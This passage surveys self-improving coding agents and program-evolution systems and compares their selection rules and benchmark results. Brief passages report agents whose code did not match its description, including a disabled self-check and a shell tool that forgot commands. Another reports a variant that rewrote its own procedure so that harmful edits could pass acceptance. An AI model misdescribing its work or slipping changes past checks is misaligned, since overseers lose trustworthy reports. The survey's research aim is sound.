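*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a successor to the DGM, gives further evidence that the method is repeatable. It kept the archive and a similar parent-selection rule but let the agents rewrite the part of the program that proposes improvements. In the original DGM, people wrote the diagnosis prompt and the agents could not change it. Over five Polyglot runs, the successor's median score rose from 14.0% to 34.0% on the development tasks and from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full benchmark.

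The same experiments show how much the original DGM depends on its prompt to produce variants worth keeping. When the task was to predict whether a conference had accepted a paper, the DGM's median score on test papers was 0. The starting agent also scored 0, because it gave its answers in the wrong format. With a diagnosis prompt rewritten by hand for this task, the DGM reached 0.59. The successor reached 0.71 without such a rewrite, though the difference between 0.59 and 0.71 was not statistically significant.

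### Transfer to other models and benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues also moved their best agents to models and benchmarks that the search had not used. In each row below, the starting agent and the improved agent run on the same model:

| Search benchmark | Test benchmark | Model in the test | Starting agent | Improved agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
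| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | o3-mini | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The agent from the SWE-bench run transferred well. It gained more with Claude 3.7 Sonnet than with the model used in the search, and on Polyglot it did almost as well as the agent the DGM had developed on that benchmark.

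Zhang and colleagues conclude that the DGM's improvements generalize across models, but the Polyglot agent's results give little support for this. With the two Claude models, it gained 1.3 and 1.2 points, or about three of the 225 exercises each, which could easily be chance. Its gain on SWE-bench was also small. One possible reason is that a Polyglot exercise mostly involves writing a single file, so tools for navigating a large repository would have helped less during the search.

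The Polyglot improvements carried over between programming languages. An agent from a DGM run that used only Python exercises did about as well in the other languages as an agent from a run that used exercises in every language.

### Weaker ancestors

Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, from iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. Greedy acceptance would not have built on either, but the DGM kept both, and their line eventually beat every earlier agent. In *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, Sakana AI, which developed the system with Jeff Clune's lab at the University of British Columbia, describes such weaker ancestors as instrumental in later breakthroughs.

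The archive also let the DGM try the same idea more than once. In this run, agents 6 and 24 both tried to improve the edit tool. Agent 6 kept the old edit command and added options for changing individual lines or pieces of text. Agent 24 replaced the command with a simpler one that swaps one exact string for another and makes no change if the string is missing or appears more than once. Agent 6 scored 23.3% and agent 24 scored 40.5%, and many later improvements built on agent 24. If a search had tried finer editing only once and produced agent 6's version, the idea might have seemed to have little value.

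These cases show that low-scoring variants can have successful descendants, but not that the search needed those variants. A drop of a few points on 60 tasks may be measurement error, in which case the archive simply kept a good agent that had scored low by chance. The search might also have reached an equally good agent by another route. Only runs with different acceptance rules can settle this, and Zhang and colleagues made several for comparison.

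The idea of keeping such variants comes from evolutionary computing, where programs improve through repeated variation and selection. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) argued that measuring progress towards a goal can prevent a search from reaching it. For example, a robot in a maze that always tries to get closer to the exit may end up in a dead end beside it, because the correct route first leads away. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) points out that the intermediate solutions leading to a goal often do not raise the score and may even lower it. Lehman and Stanley's alternative, novelty search, ignores the goal and selects candidates that behave differently from the others. It beat goal-based search at navigating mazes and at making a two-legged robot walk. Quality-diversity algorithms combine novelty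 with performance. In MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015) introduced in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, the user chooses features such as a robot's weight and speed, and the algorithm looks for a good solution for each combination, so a light, slow robot need not compete with a heavy, fast one.

The DGM takes less from this work than its terminology suggests. The factor $1/(1+n_i)$, which Zhang and colleagues call a novelty bonus, depends only on how often the system has built on an agent, so two nearly identical agents without children both receive the full bonus.

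### Sharing experience between branches

Branches in the DGM's archive are isolated from each other. A child inherits code only from its parent, so if one branch has a good edit tool and another has a good way of checking patches, neither can gain the other's improvement without developing it separately. *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by modifying agents in groups that share what they have learned.

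Their system, GEA, picks two parents at a time. It keeps the DGM's low bar for entry but measures novelty directly, by comparing which tasks each agent solves. For agents $i$ and $j$, let $z_i$ and $z_j$ be lists with a 1 for each solved task and a 0 for each failure. The distance between the agents is

$$d(i,j) = 1 - \frac{z_i \cdot z_j}{\lVert z_i\rVert\,\lVert z_j\rVert}$$

If each of two agents solves four tasks and they have two of these in common, the distance is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. Agents that solve exactly the same tasks have a distance of 0. An agent's novelty is its average distance to the four agents most similar to it, and GEA selects the two agents with the highest values of

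$$\text{score}(i) = \alpha_i\sqrt{\text{nov}(i)}$$

An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has a novelty of 0.04 scores 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that solves 30% and has a novelty of 0.16 scores 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 and ranks higher. Like the DGM, GEA can therefore choose a weaker agent over a stronger one, but it does so because the weaker agent solves different tasks. GEA also makes no random draw, so an archived agent that never ranks in the top two never becomes a parent.

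Each parent then adds its past code changes, a failed attempt at a task, the log of that attempt and the test result to a shared pool. Both parents use the whole pool to plan changes to their own code, producing two children that may combine ideas from different branches.

Weng and colleagues compared GEA with their own rerun of the DGM method. Both systems started with Claude Haiku 4.5 and switched to the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 two thirds of the way through the SWE-bench run and halfway through the Polyglot run. The DGM ran for twice as many iterations so that both systems produced about the same number of agents. A full run of either system cost around $13,000 on SWE-bench and $1,500 on Polyglot.

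| Result | DGM rerun | GEA |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent, SWE-bench Verified | 56.7% | 71.0% |
| Best agent, Polyglot | 68.3% | 88.3% |
| Fifth-best agent, SWE-bench Verified | 45.0% | 58.3% |
| Earlier agents that contributed to the best one | 9 | 17 |
| Important tools in the best agent, out of nine | 5 | 8 |

The last two rows support the explanation that sharing helped. The DGM had discovered the four tools its best agent lacked, but in other branches. Five of the tools in GEA's best agent came from different parents.

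The size of GEA's advantage over the DGM is less certain. On SWE-bench, the DGM's 56.7% matches 34 tasks out of 60 but no whole number out of 500, while GEA's 71.0% matches 355 out of 500 but no whole number out of 60. Unless these scores are averages, they come from different sets of tasks. The standard error of the DGM's score on 60 tasks would be about 6 points, so GEA's 14-point lead is probably real but could be much smaller or larger. Sharing may not account for the whole gap, because the systems also choose parents differently. Part of GEA's rise from 20.0% to 71.0% over the run may also come from the switch to a stronger model.

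Sharing also helped agents recover from damage. Weng and colleagues inserted bugs into an agent's code and counted the iterations it needed to repair them. GEA, which paired the broken agent with a working one, took 1.4 iterations on average over five trials, and the DGM took 5. Having a working example to learn from is a large advantage in such a test. But an archive of working variants contains many such examples, and the DGM's agents cannot consult them.

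## Judging a variant by something other than its own score

The DGM picks parents largely by benchmark score, so its recursive improvement depends on agents that code better also being better at modifying themselves, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in *Hyperagents*. But a change can raise an agent's score and also make its code harder to edit. That agent's descendants might then stop improving, while a lower-scoring agent with cleaner code produces much better ones.

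Wang and colleagues call this problem the metaproductivity-performance mismatch. Their Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) keeps an archive, as the DGM does, but judges a potential parent by the combined results of that agent and all its descendants. Several systems from 2026 use other evidence, such as a language model's assessment of the code or a forecast made before any test. Most of them try to reduce testing, which takes up the bulk of the loop's running time.

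### Scoring the whole family

HGM takes its name partly from the biologist Julian Huxley, who wrote about clades, groups made up of a common ancestor and all of its descendants. Mammals are one example. The clade of an agent $a$, written $C(a)$, contains $a$ and every variant that descends from it. Wang and colleagues define an agent's clade-metaproductivity (CMP) as the expected success rate of the best agent in its clade when the search ends:

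$$\text{CMP}(a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{a' \in C(a)} U(a')\Big]$$

Here $U$ is an agent's true success rate, and the expectation averages over the different ways the search might continue after modifying $a$. If the best agent in the family would solve 50% of tasks in half of these futures and 70% in the other half, the CMP of $a$ is 60%, even if $a$ itself solves only 30%.

Nobody can observe this during a search, so HGM estimates it from the tests it has already run. If $s(a')$ and $f(a')$ are the numbers of tasks that agent $a'$ has solved and failed, the estimate is the share of solved tasks across the clade:

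$$\widehat{\text{CMP}}(a) = \frac{\sum_{a' \in C(a)} s(a')}{\sum_{a' \in C(a)} \big(s(a') + f(a')\big)}$$

In this invented archive, agents A and B each have two children, and HGM has tested every agent on 20 tasks:

| Agent | Own result | Children's results | Whole clade | Estimated CMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 of 20 (60%) | 8 and 7 of 20 | 27 of 60 | 45% |
| B | 9 of 20 (45%) | 13 and 14 of 20 | 36 of 60 | 60% |

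A is the better coder, and the DGM's formula would pick it almost twice as often as B. But both of A's children are worse than A and both of B's are better than B, so HGM favours B.

HGM doesn't simply take the highest estimate, because estimates from few tests are unreliable. It uses Thompson sampling, a standard way to balance trying promising options against learning about uncertain ones. For each agent, it draws a random number from a beta distribution, a curve over possible success rates that becomes narrower as tests accumulate:

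$$\theta_a \sim \text{Beta}\big(\tau(1+s_C),\ \tau(1+f_C)\big)$$

The symbols $s_C$ and $f_C$ are the clade's total successes and failures. HGM modifies the agent with the highest draw. The factor $\tau$ is the total budget divided by the remaining budget, so it starts at 1 and grows, making the draws less random towards the end. In the example, B's draw beats A's about 95% of the time at the start and, if the results stay the same, about 99% of the time when half the budget is gone. B's children get their own draws, and the draw for the child that solved 14 tasks would often beat B's.

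The estimate is an average over a clade's test results, whereas CMP concerns the clade's best agent. A clade with one agent at 80% and three at 20% averages only 35% if HGM tests them equally. HGM reduces the gap by testing promising agents more often. If the strong agent gets 70 tests and the others get ten each, the average rises to 62%.

The scores of an agent's descendants can also mislead. A new edit to B starts from B's own code, which solves 45% of the tasks, without the changes that made B's children better. If those children improved through lucky edits, B's high estimate is a poor predictor of how well its next child will do. And HGM has to judge an agent with no descendants by its own score alone, much as the systems it was meant to improve on do.

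### Making variants and testing them separately

In the DGM, a new variant that fails nine tasks in a row still uses up the rest of its batch of tests. HGM avoids this by choosing at every step between making a new variant and running one existing variant on one more task. It makes a new variant whenever

$$N^{0.6} \ge m$$

where $N$ is the number of tests so far and $m$ is the number of agents in the archive. This allows about 16 agents after 100 tests and 55 after 800, or an average of about 15 tests per agent by the end. A second round of Thompson sampling, based on each agent's own results, picks which agent to test.

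HGM can run many of these steps in parallel, since no step has to wait for a full batch. This introduces a bias, because easy tasks tend to finish first. Wang and colleagues saw many agents succeed on their first ten tasks before their success rates dropped quickly. The bias had almost disappeared after 50 tests, but most agents in an 800-test search get far fewer than that.

HGM guards against some of this luck by choosing its final agent cautiously. It returns the agent with the highest 1st percentile, which is the success rate that the agent's true rate has a 99% chance of exceeding, given its results. This 1st percentile is about 46% for an agent that has solved five out of five tasks and about 52% for one that has solved 40 out of 60, so HGM would return the second agent.

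### The link to the Gödel machine

Wang and colleagues prove that a system that knew every agent's true CMP could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine, under these assumptions:

- Only the final agent's performance counts, with no reward or loss along the way.
- Trials are repeatable, so an agent's expected result on a task doesn't depend on when it runs or on what happened before.
- Searching for proofs uses none of the budget.
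- Every self-modification costs exactly one unit of a known, finite budget.

The theorem's Gödel machine holds only one parent and one child at a time. It keeps one and can never return to the other, so the final agent must be the one it keeps or a descendant of that agent. Each agent's CMP therefore equals the expected final result of keeping that agent, and the machine makes the best decision by keeping the one with the higher CMP.

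These assumptions suit a laboratory, where developers can reset a container after each test and throw away every agent except the last, but not an agent that modifies itself while doing real work. Schmidhuber's original machine has a single life. As Wang and colleagues point out, it can't repeat trials, and proofs take time it could have used to earn reward. If an agent deletes a customer's database after a bad edit to itself, it can't start over, and the loss counts even if its final version is excellent.

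The theorem also concerns the true CMP, which HGM can only estimate. It doesn't bound the error in that estimate or how much the error worsens HGM's results. It justifies measuring descendants in this setting, but only experiments can show whether HGM measures them well enough.

### Do relatives predict later improvement?

To test their estimate, Wang and colleagues looked back at finished searches. For each agent they took the highest score among its descendants and calculated how well different measures predicted it. For HGM, they left out the agent's own tests and the whole branch containing the best descendant, since including them would partly use the answer to predict itself. The weighted correlations give more influence to predictions based on more tests:

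| System and predictor | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA, agent's own score | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| DGM, agent's own score | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
| HGM, rest of the clade | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |

An agent's own score only weakly predicted its descendants' success, which supports the claim of a mismatch between coding ability and the ability to self-modify. But some of that weakness is due to measurement error, because a noisy score would correlate poorly with later results even if the two abilities were perfectly correlated.

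HGM's advantage is harder to interpret because each row comes from a different search. SICA and the DGM use the same predictor here, yet their weighted results on SWE-bench differ by 0.16. HGM's figure also covers only agents with at least two tested branches, because an agent with one branch has nothing left after the exclusions. A fairer test would apply both predictors to the same agents in one tree.

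### Similar accuracy in less time

Wang and colleagues then compared the three systems directly. All started from the same agent, used the same models and had a budget of 800 task evaluations:

| System | SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| DGM | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
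| HGM | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

SICA's SWE-bench run broke down after 45% of its budget, when its requests repeatedly exceeded the language model's input limit. SICA tests every version on the full set, so the 360 evaluations it completed cover only about six versions. Its 50.0% score therefore reflects this failure more than the effect of greedy acceptance.

HGM was only slightly more accurate than the DGM. It solved 34 SWE-bench tasks to the DGM's 32, and the Polyglot percentages correspond to 18 and 16 solved tasks out of 59. Wang and colleagues report one result for each system and benchmark, without error bars, and a repeat could easily reverse a two-task gap.

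Ren and colleagues provide a better check because they ran both systems three times on 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks. HGM's average was only one task higher than the DGM's, and each system had a standard deviation of 1.7 points. HGM took 15.7 hours, and the DGM took 43.2. HGM was faster in both studies, but the evidence that it finds better agents is weak. HGM changes both the choice of parents and the schedule of tests, so we can't tell from these comparisons how much each contributes. Running steps in parallel would save time even if judging by descendants had no benefit.

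In a larger search with GPT-5 mini, HGM ran 8,000 evaluations across all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and the agent's success rate rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang and colleagues then tested the final agent on tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a related benchmark, excluding any used in the search. It solved 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for the starting agent and 39.6% for SWE-agent, a leading human-designed agent, using the same model. Some of the gain carried over to new tasks, though the lead over SWE-agent was a single task.

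One of HGM's variants rewrote its own procedure to make several modifications in a row after a single instruction to improve itself. An acceptance rule then tests only the combined result, so it can accept a harmful change along with a useful one.

### Comparing failures before making an edit

HGM uses more evidence to choose which agent to modify than to choose what to change, since each edit responds to one failed attempt at one task. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps HGM's selection rule but bases edits on more evidence. Its system, MGM, can show an agent two of its own attempts at different tasks and prompt it to find a pattern. It can also show the agent how a variant from another branch handled the same task, preferably one that the other variant solved. When neither comparison is available, MGM uses a single failure.

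Suppose an agent fails a task that depends on five parts of its code. The fault could be in any of them. If the agent also fails a second task that shares only two of those parts, and the same fault caused both failures, it must be in one of those two. Liu and colleagues prove, in a simplified model, that such comparisons make a successful repair more likely. The proof assumes that the comparison is sound. If the two failures had different causes, looking for a common one would lead to an edit in the wrong place.

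Both systems ran for 200 evaluations and produced 24 new variants, using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model with downloadable weights:

| Result | Starting agent | HGM | MGM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| Polyglot | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro, after the Polyglot search | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, after the Polyglot search | 41.7% | 43.3% | 55.0% |

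The gap on SWE-bench Verified is only three tasks, but on Polyglot it is about nine, and MGM's agent also did better on two benchmarks outside the search. When Liu and colleagues removed the comparison between branches, the Polyglot score fell to 74.6%, below HGM's. When they removed the comparison between tasks, it was 79.7%. These differences are large, but the researchers could do only a few independent runs and acknowledge that the variation between runs is uncertain.

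MGM needs no extra tests because it reuses attempts already in the archive. When choosing which tests to run, however, it favours tasks that some earlier agent has failed. This gives more branches a task in common, but an agent that happens to receive more of these tasks can look worse than it is. Early in a search there is little to compare, so MGM behaves much like HGM.

### Letting a language model compare the code

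A full test isn't the only way to tell that an edit is bad. Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada (2026), in *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, have a language model read the source code of two agents and pick the better one. This judge never sees the benchmark tasks or results. Their system, SIFT, compares each new agent with up to ten of the strongest in the archive and combines the wins and losses using the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each agent $i$ a strength $\theta_i$ such that

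$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\theta_i}{\theta_i + \theta_j}$$

An agent with a strength of 3 should beat one with a strength of 1 in three comparisons out of four. SIFT then ranks agents by strength and by measured accuracy, and chooses a parent with probability

$$P(i) \propto \frac{e^{-\alpha r_b(i) - \beta r_a(i)}}{(1+v_i)^{\eta}}$$

where $r_b$ is the agent's rank by strength, $r_a$ is its rank by accuracy, and $v_i$ is how many times SIFT has already modified it. The constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\eta$ set the influence of each part. An agent that is still waiting for its tests borrows its parent's accuracy, so SIFT can build on it before any results arrive.

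Ten comparisons cost about $0.44 and take two and a half minutes of processor time, while testing an agent on 50 Polyglot tasks with o3-mini costs $6 and takes 2.6 hours. SIFT still runs these tests, but the search doesn't have to wait for them. SIFT gives every agent the same 50 tasks because Fu and colleagues found that HGM's random choice of tasks can make an agent look good only because it was given easy ones.

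On the full Polyglot benchmark with o3-mini, SIFT scored 35.1%, compared with 29.8% for a search without the judge and 30.7% for the DGM. Three repeats of SIFT scored between 32.0% and 35.6%. Fu and colleagues also rank SIFT's 31.1% with a Qwen model above HGM's 30.5%, but that comparison means little because HGM's score is consistent with a set of 59 tasks, while SIFT's comes from all 225.

A second experiment suggests that the judge can catch faults that scores miss. On TerminalBench, a set of long tasks carried out in a terminal, Fu and colleagues selected agents by their results on 50 tasks or by the judge's ranking. They then tested each selected agent three times on all 89 tasks:

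| Agent | Solved during the search, out of 50 | Average solved in full tests, out of 89 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 14 | 26.0 |
| Judge's first choice | 18 | 32.7 |
| Highest score in the same search | 19 | 25.0 |
| Highest score in a search without the judge | 19 | 26.0 |

Neither of the agents that won on score showed any gain in the full tests. One agent's main addition was a program for checking its own answers, but it was switched off by default. The agent's new shell tool was described as remembering earlier commands, but it started afresh on every call. The judge found both problems by reading the code. Each search ran only once, so this example can't give a reliable estimate of the benefit.

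The judge's quality matters most near the top of the ranking. The rank correlation between the judge's ranking and full-test results was 0.72 with GPT-5.4 and 0.71 with the weaker GPT-5. Among its own top five agents, however, GPT-5 ordered pairs correctly only half the time, while GPT-5.4 got every pair right. The format of the code also matters. In a separate test with a Qwen judge, the correlation was 0.68 when the judge read complete files and 0.40 when it read only the changes.

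A judge like this may prefer code that resembles good code it has seen before, so it could rank an unusual idea that works below a familiar one that does little. The judge in SIFT's best runs was also stronger than the coding model, so some of the improvement may come from the judge's greater knowledge rather than from the agent's ability to improve itself. With GPT-5 mini as the judge, the o3-mini search reached 31.6%, only four tasks more than without a judge. A single strength per agent also hides trade-offs, such as an edit that helps with long debugging sessions but hurts on simple repairs.

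### Predicting the score of an edit

HGM has no information about an edit it hasn't tested. Until a new agent has test results, HGM's draws for it average 50%, whatever the edit contains. Darzi, Balija and He (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, try to fill this gap with a simple predictor:

$$\hat{v} = w_0 R_{\text{parent}} + w_1 e_1 + \dots + w_8 e_8 + b$$

$R_{\text{parent}}$ is the parent's success rate, and $e_1$ to $e_8$ are numbers that summarize the text of the edit. A language-processing model turns the edit into 1,536 numbers, and a random projection compresses those to eight. The researchers fit the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ on 96 tested edits and then keep them fixed. In each of the next 24 rounds, the agent proposes eight edits, and only the one with the highest predicted score is tested.

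In the first round, every edit has the same parent, so the predictor can tell them apart only by their text. In all four combinations of model and benchmark, the edit it chose led to between 1.7 and 3.0 percentage points more held-out tasks solved than an arbitrary choice. But predicted and measured scores were only weakly correlated, with a rank correlation of 0.18 to 0.34.

Darzi and colleagues gave HGM's parent-selection rule the same total number of evaluations and repeated each experiment 12 times, far more often than most studies in this field:

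| Held-out tasks | Starting agent | HGM's rule | Predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+, GPT-4o | 81.2% | 85.1% | 87.0% |
| HumanEval+, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.3% | 86.5% | 86.6% |
| Polyglot, GPT-4o | 22.0% | 25.7% | 28.4% |
| Polyglot, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.4% | 64.0% | 65.2% |

With GPT-4o on HumanEval+, a set of short Python problems, the predictor beat HGM's rule by 1.92 points. The 95% interval runs from −0.87 to 4.70, so the true difference could be zero. The experiment does add to the evidence for HGM's rule, which raised the average held-out score by between 3.7 and 6.6 points over the 12 runs.

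The predictor saves less testing than it seems to, because preparing it uses more than four fifths of the evaluation budget. The remainder is enough to test only 24 edits, while HGM's rule tests 144 or 176. A longer search would spread this preparation over more rounds, but the predictor would also become less reliable. It learns only from edits to the starting agent and to that agent's children, so it will tend to score edits higher if they resemble early successes. A new kind of edit may get a low prediction only because nothing like it appeared among the 96 examples, and since it is then never tested, nobody finds out that the prediction was wrong.

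*Predict Before You Modify* (Xie, Xu and Jiang, 2026) avoids this problem by using forecasts only to improve edits, never to reject them. A forecaster, which is a language model with editable instructions and code, predicts how an edit will affect each task. If the predicted overall score is below the parent's, the agent sees the forecast and may revise the edit once. The new variant is then tested regardless of the forecast, so the results show when a forecast was wrong and the forecaster can learn from the error.

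Every five generations, the agent proposes a new version of the forecaster. The current and proposed versions both predict the outcomes of the next five edits, which are new to both. The proposed version replaces the current one only if its task predictions are more accurate and its predictions of the overall score are no worse. In the coding experiments, the proposed version had the lower prediction error for tasks in 19 of 28 comparisons.

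Over five runs on Polyglot, Xie and colleagues' method had a median gain of 13.25 percentage points on 166 held-out tasks, compared with 5.42 for the DGM successor they built on. Forecasts and revisions use extra tokens, but the method kept a smaller advantage when both systems had the same token budget. It could still discourage stepping stones, which are edits that lower the score at first but help later, because the initial drop triggers a revision. Xie and colleagues leave predicting such delayed benefits to future work.

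### Choosing changes without task scores

ELITE combines the compatible parts of several edits without using scores or predicted scores. A language model first reads the edits and classifies their parts as complementary, redundant, conflicting, incomplete or needlessly complex. In one round, one edit made the shell tool report whether a command had failed, and another let it read very long output without timing out. The combined version did both, whereas a rule that picks one winner would have lost one of these improvements.

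This saves a great deal of computation. With the DeepSeek-V4-Flash model, an ELITE search took 4.9 hours and cost about $8, compared with 15.7 hours and $30 for HGM. Ren and colleagues also kept ELITE's seven edits per round and changed only how the next version was chosen:

| How the next version is chosen | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent, no changes | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
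| Combine compatible parts (ELITE) | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |
| Pick the highest scorer on 30 Pro tasks | 91.7% | 70.0% | 62.0% |
| A language model picks one edit | 83.3% | 68.0% | 64.0% |
| Pairwise judging, as in SIFT | 85.0% | 72.0% | 46.0% |

Choosing by score worked best on the benchmark that supplied the scores and less well on the other two. This fits the idea that repeated selection on one set of tasks favours changes that suit those tasks. The fall to 46.0% with pairwise judging suggests that it is risky to rely on a judge alone, which SIFT avoids by combining its judge with test results. However, ELITE's figures are averages of three runs, while the other rules ran only once each.

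ELITE depends heavily on how well the model understands code. With Qwen-3.7-Plus, ELITE raised the share of Pro tasks solved from 33.3% to 45.6%, below HGM's 48.3% and the DGM's 50.0%. With the much stronger Claude Opus 5.5 and a different starting agent, it raised the Pro score from 71.7% to 83.3% and the SWE-bench Verified score from 70.0% to 78.0%.

In one run, its checks rejected seven of 48 edits, six of them because of false alarms from a type check. They also accepted two harmful updates, because they can't detect when a version runs correctly but solves fewer tasks. Testing all five accepted versions on 60 tasks each after the search would take 300 evaluations, fewer than half of HGM's 800, and would let developers return to an earlier version if the last one turned out worse.

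## How code-evolution systems store and replace programs

Unlike ELITE, which avoids task scores during its search, code-evolution systems rely on them entirely. A language model repeatedly rewrites a program, and an automatic evaluator scores each version. Google DeepMind introduced FunSearch in 2023 and its successor, AlphaEvolve, in 2025. Google engineer Tamulevičius has since announced AlphaEvolve's general release on Google Cloud. Several open systems, including OpenEvolve, copy AlphaEvolve's design.

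Most of these systems make programs compete for places, so a new program can replace an old one, whereas the DGM keeps every working agent.

### FunSearch and its islands

In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) applied FunSearch to the cap set problem, which is to find the largest set of vectors with entries 0, 1 and 2 in which no three vectors sum to zero modulo 3. The researchers wrote a loop that adds vectors to the set one at a time, and the language model rewrote only the function that ranks the candidates for the next vector. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a set of 512 vectors, larger than any known before.

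FunSearch discards a program that exceeds its time or memory limit or returns invalid output. Every other program goes to one of several islands, which are populations that evolve independently. To make a new program, FunSearch picks an island at random, shows the model two programs from it and stores the result on the same island.

Within an island, FunSearch groups programs that get the same score on every input. Suppose two programs build sets of 9, 20 and 40 vectors in three, four and five dimensions, and a third builds sets of 9, 18 and 42. All three average 23, but the third goes into a different group because it succeeds in different places. The chance of drawing group $i$, with overall score $s_i$, is

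$$P_i = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}, \qquad T = T_0\left(1-\frac{n \bmod N}{N}\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of programs on the island, and $T_0$ and $N$ are constants. At $T = 1$, a group that scores one point higher than another is 2.7 times as likely to be drawn, and at $T = 0.5$ it is 7.4 times as likely. As the island fills up, $T$ falls and the draw becomes greedier. Whenever $n$ reaches a multiple of $N$, $T$ jumps back to $T_0$ and weaker groups get another chance. Within the chosen group, FunSearch favours shorter programs.

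Every four hours, FunSearch ranks its islands by the score of their best program and deletes every program on the worse half. It restarts each of these islands with the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island. A weak program can therefore survive if its island also has a strong one, but a promising line of programs can disappear if it is slow to produce a high score.

### OpenEvolve's grid

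FunSearch evolves a single function of up to about 20 lines and needs millions of samples from the model. AlphaEvolve can evolve files of several hundred lines with thousands of samples. Its code is not public, so the clearest account of this kind of storage comes from OpenEvolve, which combines islands with MAP-Elites. Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *ThetaEvolve*, describe its rules, and Nian, Park and colleagues (2026), in *RankEvolve*, give the settings they used when they evolved formulas for ranking search results:

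1. The evaluator runs the new program. A program that fails gets no place in the grid, although its error messages can help the model with later attempts.
2. A program that passes joins its parent's island.
3. OpenEvolve measures chosen features of the program and finds the matching cell in that island's grid. Nian and colleagues used code length and edit distance from other programs, with 12 ranges for each, which makes 144 cells per island.
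4. If the cell is empty, the program takes it. If not, the program replaces the occupant only if it has a higher score.
5. From time to time, OpenEvolve copies good programs to neighbouring islands, where they must win a cell under the same rule. Nian and colleagues copied the top 15% every 20 iterations and let no program migrate twice.

The rule greedily keeps only the best program in each cell, but it preserves diversity by keeping programs in different cells. The number of cells determines which tendency dominates. With one island and one cell, the rule is ordinary greedy acceptance. With a huge number of cells, almost every program lands in an empty one, and the system keeps nearly everything that works, as the DGM does. Nian and colleagues' three islands had 432 cells in total, and their longest run lasted 300 steps. There were enough cells for every program to have its own, so the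 rule could reject a program only when it landed in the same cell as a better one.

OpenEvolve also limits the total number of programs. When it exceeds the limit, it ranks all of them together and deletes the lowest scorers, sparing only the best program and the newest. This partly defeats the purpose of the grid, since a program that is alone in its cell can still be deleted for having a low score. The circle-packing experiment described in *OpenEvolve* (2025) used a tight limit of 60 programs on four islands and later 70 on five, or about 14 per island. Wang, Su and colleagues raised the limit to 10,000.

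Length and edit distance also describe only what a program looks like, so they can treat two programs as different even when they do the same thing. FunSearch instead groups programs by their results. *CodeEvolve* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) lets users choose features of either kind, such as properties of the code or how its running time behaves. It never copies an island's best program elsewhere, which keeps one strong program from taking over every island.

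### Five programs on a 2-by-2 grid

In this invented example, one island has a grid with two ranges for length (short and long) and two for difference from other programs (similar and different). The five programs arrive in order:

| Program | Parent | Cell | Score | Grid | Single greedy incumbent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | Short, similar | 50 | Takes an empty cell | Becomes the incumbent |
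| B | A | Long, similar | 60 | Takes an empty cell | Replaces A |
| C | B | Short, different | 40 | Takes an empty cell | Rejected |
| D | B | Long, similar | 55 | Rejected, because B scores 60 | Rejected |
| E | C | Short, different | 65 | Replaces C | Never written, because C is gone |

The grid ends up with A, B and E, and one empty cell. The greedy search keeps only B. It never reaches E, the best program, because E descends from C, which the search discards for scoring 20 points less than its parent.

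The grid keeps A and rejects D, although D has the higher score, because D had to compete with B while A had no competitor. If D would have led to a better program, the grid has lost that opportunity. The example also assumes that C leads to a better program, but many low-scoring programs don't, so keeping them can waste evaluations that a greedy search would use on B.

Nian and colleagues' system picks one of three methods at random to choose a parent: drawing any program from the island, drawing one from an archive of top programs, or drawing one with odds that depend on its score.

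### What DeepMind has published about AlphaEvolve's storage

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes the database's algorithm only as inspired by MAP-Elites and island models. The database is meant to bring earlier ideas back into later prompts while balancing improvement of the best programs against exploration. The paper doesn't give the features, the number of islands, the database's size or the rule for replacing a program. The five steps above are therefore OpenEvolve's interpretation, and AlphaEvolve may work differently.

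It is unclear which programs AlphaEvolve admits to its database. Novikov and colleagues' pseudocode adds every evaluated program, but its caption mentions only promising ones. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes returning only correct, top-ranked programs to the database. It also gives program length and code complexity as examples of diversity measures.

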